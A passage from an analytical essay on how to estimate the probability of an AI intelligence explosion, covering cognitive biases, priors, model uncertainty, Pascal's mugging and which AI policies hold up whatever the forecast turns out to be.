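Tversky and Derek Koehler generalised the finding in 1994 as support theory. It holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and that an event seems more probable when its description spells out the ways it could happen. In one of their experiments, students estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a random death had a natural cause. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%.

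The effect can mislead sceptics as well as believers, because listing obstacles to an explosion makes failure seem more likely, just as listing routes to one makes success seem more likely. People also give too little weight to whatever the list omits. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start, with a final branch for "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes, the probability people gave the final branch should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. A story in which AI research accelerates smoothly is like the shortened diagram, because it leaves out most of the ways the process could stall.

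A forecaster can reduce these errors by describing both outcomes in equal detail and making their probabilities add up to 100%. Counting cases instead of estimating percentages also helps. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what *percentage* of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked *how many* of 100 men were in each group, only 25% did. Imagining 100 possible futures and counting those that contain an intelligence explosion may help in the same way.

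### Doubt about the model itself

Careful arithmetic can still start from the wrong model. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord and his co-authors Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discussed calculations that a particle collider had a minute chance of destroying the Earth. If such a calculation gives one in a billion but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake, the possible mistake matters far more than the calculated figure. They therefore split the probability in two:

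P(explosion) = P(model is sound) × P(explosion, if it is sound) + P(model is unsound) × P(explosion, if it is unsound)

Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of an intelligence explosion, and a reader has 30% trust in the model and would put the chance at 5% without it. Her estimate should be 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 5%, or 27.5%. If refining the model raised its figure from 80% to 95%, her estimate would rise only to 32%. If her trust in the model rose to 60% instead, her estimate would rise to 50%. She would learn more from testing whether the model fits AI research at all than from improving its parameters.

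The 5% needs as much thought as the 80%, because it gets most of the weight when trust in the models is low. Raising it to 20% would lift her estimate to 38%. Published models can give only the probability that holds if they are sound. Trust in them should stay well below 100%, partly because they use an equation designed for much slower growth.

### What to assume before looking at AI

A reader who distrusts the models falls back on something close to what statisticians call a prior, a probability held before considering the specific evidence. Thorstad gives a low prior to the "extraordinary" claim of sustained accelerating growth, and even says that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial".

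The economist Bryan Caplan took a similar position on Econlib (2013). He observed that clever people don't become steadily cleverer, even when they devote their lives to studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. His default was "I'll believe it when I see it." Aircraft speed fits his second point. The record rose about seventyfold between the Wright brothers' first flight and 1976, and no jet has beaten it since.

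Caplan's readers replied that programmers can rewrite software, whereas people can't rewrite their own brains, and that a process that has to level off may do so far above the human level. One asked whether Caplan would have said "I'll believe it when I see it" about the first atomic bomb. These are fair replies. Aircraft speeds levelled off only after aircraft became many times faster than any bird, and waiting to see is a poor policy when the first observation may come too late to be useful.

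Other economists think history makes a great acceleration less surprising. Robin Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. The shift to farming made growth roughly 250 times faster, and the shift to industry roughly 60 times faster. After another shift of that size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. But two shifts are a very small sample, and the pattern provides no evidence about whether AI would cause a third.

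In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a single equation to estimates of world output over the last 12,000 years. In his model, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, because a larger economy supports more people, who have more ideas. In his median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman knows this is impossible, so he treats the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable, not as a forecast. The output figures for ancient economies are largely guesses, based on population figures that are also guesses, and growth has been slowing since the 1960s.

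A plausible explanation for the slowdown is that rich families began to have fewer children, so more output no longer produced more people. AI could restore the loop if companies could turn extra output into extra artificial researchers. That is a reason not to call faster growth extraordinary, but it assumes that AI can do the research, so we still need evidence about AI itself. Roodman and Hanson also describe the whole economy, whereas AI research could speed up greatly for a year before economic statistics showed much change.

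The prior matters more when the other evidence is weak. Suppose two people start at 1% and 20%, then see evidence ten times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. They should move to 9% and 71%. The present evidence is probably much weaker than that. If AI has nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, we would expect this before an explosion, but also before a speed-up that soon fades. If this evidence is twice as likely in the first case, the two people move only to 2% and 33%, so they can agree about every recent measurement and still disagree widely about the probability of an explosion.

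### Whether "could" is doing the work of "will"

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), the philosopher Luciano Floridi accused believers in an intelligence explosion of treating a bare possibility as a reason for alarm. An unknown relative could have just died and left you ten million dollars, in the sense that the idea contains no contradiction, but you would be foolish to plan around it. He contrasted this with saying "I could be sick tomorrow" when you already feel unwell, where "could" is based on some evidence.

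Floridi criticized other substitutes for evidence. One was the conditional claim that if a superintelligence appeared, we would be in deep trouble. He granted this, but added that the same is true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. Another was extrapolation, which he illustrated with a joke from The Economist. The average American turkey had grown from 13 pounds in 1929 to over 30, so at that rate turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000.

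His distinction is sound, and it applies to Vinge's step from "can happen" to "will". It fits the recent literature less well. Chan and colleagues write that "preliminary evidence suggests" an explosion could happen, and they are open about the gaps in that evidence. Their claim rests on early signs rather than on mere possibility, but whether those signs will lead to an explosion is still open, and they don't claim otherwise.

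Some of the wording does drift from what could happen to what will. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, begin by claiming that AI able to speed up research "could" drive a century of technological progress in a few years. By the end of their abstract, they urge preparation for what an explosion "would bring", and their title refers to *the* intelligence explosion, as if it were certain to happen. Their introduction does include a claim about likelihood, that there is a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, but readers can take that phrase to mean very different probabilities. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of those responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

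The charge therefore applies more to how people read these papers than to the arguments in them. Writers could prevent much of the misreading by giving even a rough probability. Floridi was himself very confident in the other direction. He bet that no program would win the gold medal in a well-known conversation contest by July 2018, and none did. But like Brooks, he also based his confidence on ignorance, calling any concern about superintelligence "laughable" because nobody knew how to begin engineering true AI.

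### Preparing for something that may not happen

Belief and action need different standards. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the event, multiplied by the harm the precaution would prevent, exceeds the cost of the precaution. Homeowners insure against fire without believing that a fire is likely. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that the possible harms, including loss of human control over AI and the collapse of checks on political power, are large enough to justify urgent preparation despite great uncertainty. They want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence comes in.

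They prioritise finding out what is happening inside AI companies. Governments could require standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving and how companies divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Independent evaluators could test systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company as nuclear inspectors do at power stations. The more sceptical *Should we be afraid of AI?* makes a similar recommendation, comparing the future of AI to a dark room in which it is better to turn on the light than to panic about monsters.

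Chan and colleagues also want governments to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, such as limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, options for pausing particular research at data centres, and methods for verifying international agreements. Rival states could share incident reports and run war games to lower the risk that one attacks another to stop it pulling ahead.

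The remaining priority is to help society adapt. Governments would write emergency plans, set legal limits on their own use of AI, and pay for defences such as medicines against engineered diseases. Some of this has to start early because physical defences are slow to deploy. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

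These measures have drawbacks, some of which Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Delay would postpone benefits such as new medicines. A government could also abuse such powers, for example by slowing research at every company except one it favours.

### Tiny probabilities and limited attention

A well-known defect of the rule about probability and harm is that anyone free to invent the stakes can use it to justify any demand, however improbable the story. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky devised and Bostrom developed, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You think there is only a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth, but if he raises his offer to many trillions of times the value of the wallet, the rule requires you to hand it over.

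An argument for preparing for an intelligence explosion is flawed if it would work equally well at a probability of one in a trillion. Most current estimates are far higher. Even the sceptical superforecasters gave a threefold acceleration before 2029 an 8% chance, and societies routinely prepare for floods and epidemics that are less likely than that in any given year. The objection becomes serious when an argument moves from acceleration, which has some evidence behind it, to human extinction, and counts every life that might ever have existed as part of the loss. A recommendation is more trustworthy if it still holds when the stakes are assumed to be large but limited.

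Concern about an intelligence explosion can also draw attention and money away from other problems. Floridi called the whole subject "irresponsibly distracting" from famine, poverty and environmental disaster. Thorstad writes that belief in the singularity hypothesis contributed to a shift in charitable giving away from global health and development. A donor who moves a million dollars from malaria nets to AI safety gives up a measurable benefit. The objection is much weaker against measures that governments would want anyway, such as inspecting AI companies, which takes money and expertise but hardly competes with famine relief.

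### Policies that don't depend on the forecast

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would prefer not to use the probability at all. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories had to redesign their layout around electric motors before they gained much from them, and the gains took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that their argument holds even if progress in AI *methods* speeds up without limit, because organisations would still have to learn to use the results.

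Some critics object that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no solid basis. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but AI has no comparable record or exact model. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls giving such probabilities "pseudo-quantification". The critics also distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. When astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, it was already either on course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war depends on events that have not happened yet. An intelligence explosion involves both kinds of uncertainty. Experiments could show whether extra researchers can replace chips, but not what governments will decide.

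Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions prove wrong. Their examples include transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers, early-warning systems and better defences for vulnerable computer systems. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue against broad restrictions on who may build or release powerful models. They say such restrictions burden companies because of what criminals might do, and are hard to maintain when others can match the best systems within months. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software for similar reasons but later gave up, and that software became the basis of online banking.

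Their case against restrictions has weak points. If probabilities are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they also can't support much confidence that restrictions would do more harm than good. The claim that restrictions gain only a few months assumes that AI research continues at its ordinary pace. If it were running ten times as fast, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years at the old pace. The critical essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects to their inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects arrive gradually, but it allows that their policy conclusions may be correct for different reasons. People who disagree about the forecast can therefore support some of the same measures.

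### Where the probability changes the advice

The table uses invented payoffs to show where the approaches differ. Positive numbers are benefits to society, and negative numbers are losses.

| Measure | If no explosion happens | If one happens | Worthwhile if the chance of an explosion is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better computer security for hospitals and power grids | +5 | +20 | anything |
| Reporting and outside audits at AI companies | −1 | +50 | above 2% |
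| Encouraging the open release of powerful models | +10 | −40 | below 20% |
| Strict licensing of powerful models | −30 | +70 | above 30% |

On these numbers, someone who weighs costs and benefits by their probability and someone who looks for robust policies would give nearly the same advice if the probability of an explosion is between 2% and 20%. Both would strengthen security, require reports and audits, accept open models and reject strict licensing. Above 20%, they would disagree about open release, which does more harm than good on average, although Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously continue it. Above 30%, they would also disagree about licensing, which becomes worthwhile on average but still does serious harm if no explosion comes. Below 2%, audits are no longer worthwhile on the cost-benefit view, but Narayanan and Kapoor would keep them because they also help with ordinary AI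 risks.

The thresholds depend on the payoffs. If licensing prevented ten times as much harm, it would be worthwhile at any probability of an explosion above about 4%. With large enough stakes, the threshold falls almost to zero, which is the problem of Pascal's mugging again. If licensing made an explosion more dangerous, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, no probability would justify it. Much of the apparent disagreement about the likelihood of an explosion is about whether restrictions work.

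Governments can also change their decisions later. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues for keeping options open, on the assumptions that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, and that some government oversight is inevitable. A government could, for example, prepare a licensing system now and impose it only after a warning sign, such as a sharp rise in the pace of research. Suppose that preparing the system loses 1 point, and that the sign appears before 80% of explosions and in 10% of the cases where none is coming. At a 10% chance of an explosion, this plan would gain about 2 points on average, while imposing the system now would lose 20.

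The plan depends on acting in time. If licensing came so late that it prevented only half as much harm, the average gain would become a loss of about 1 point. Reports that reach governments a year after the event would be useless for this purpose, as would a warning sign if legislators started debating it only when it appeared.
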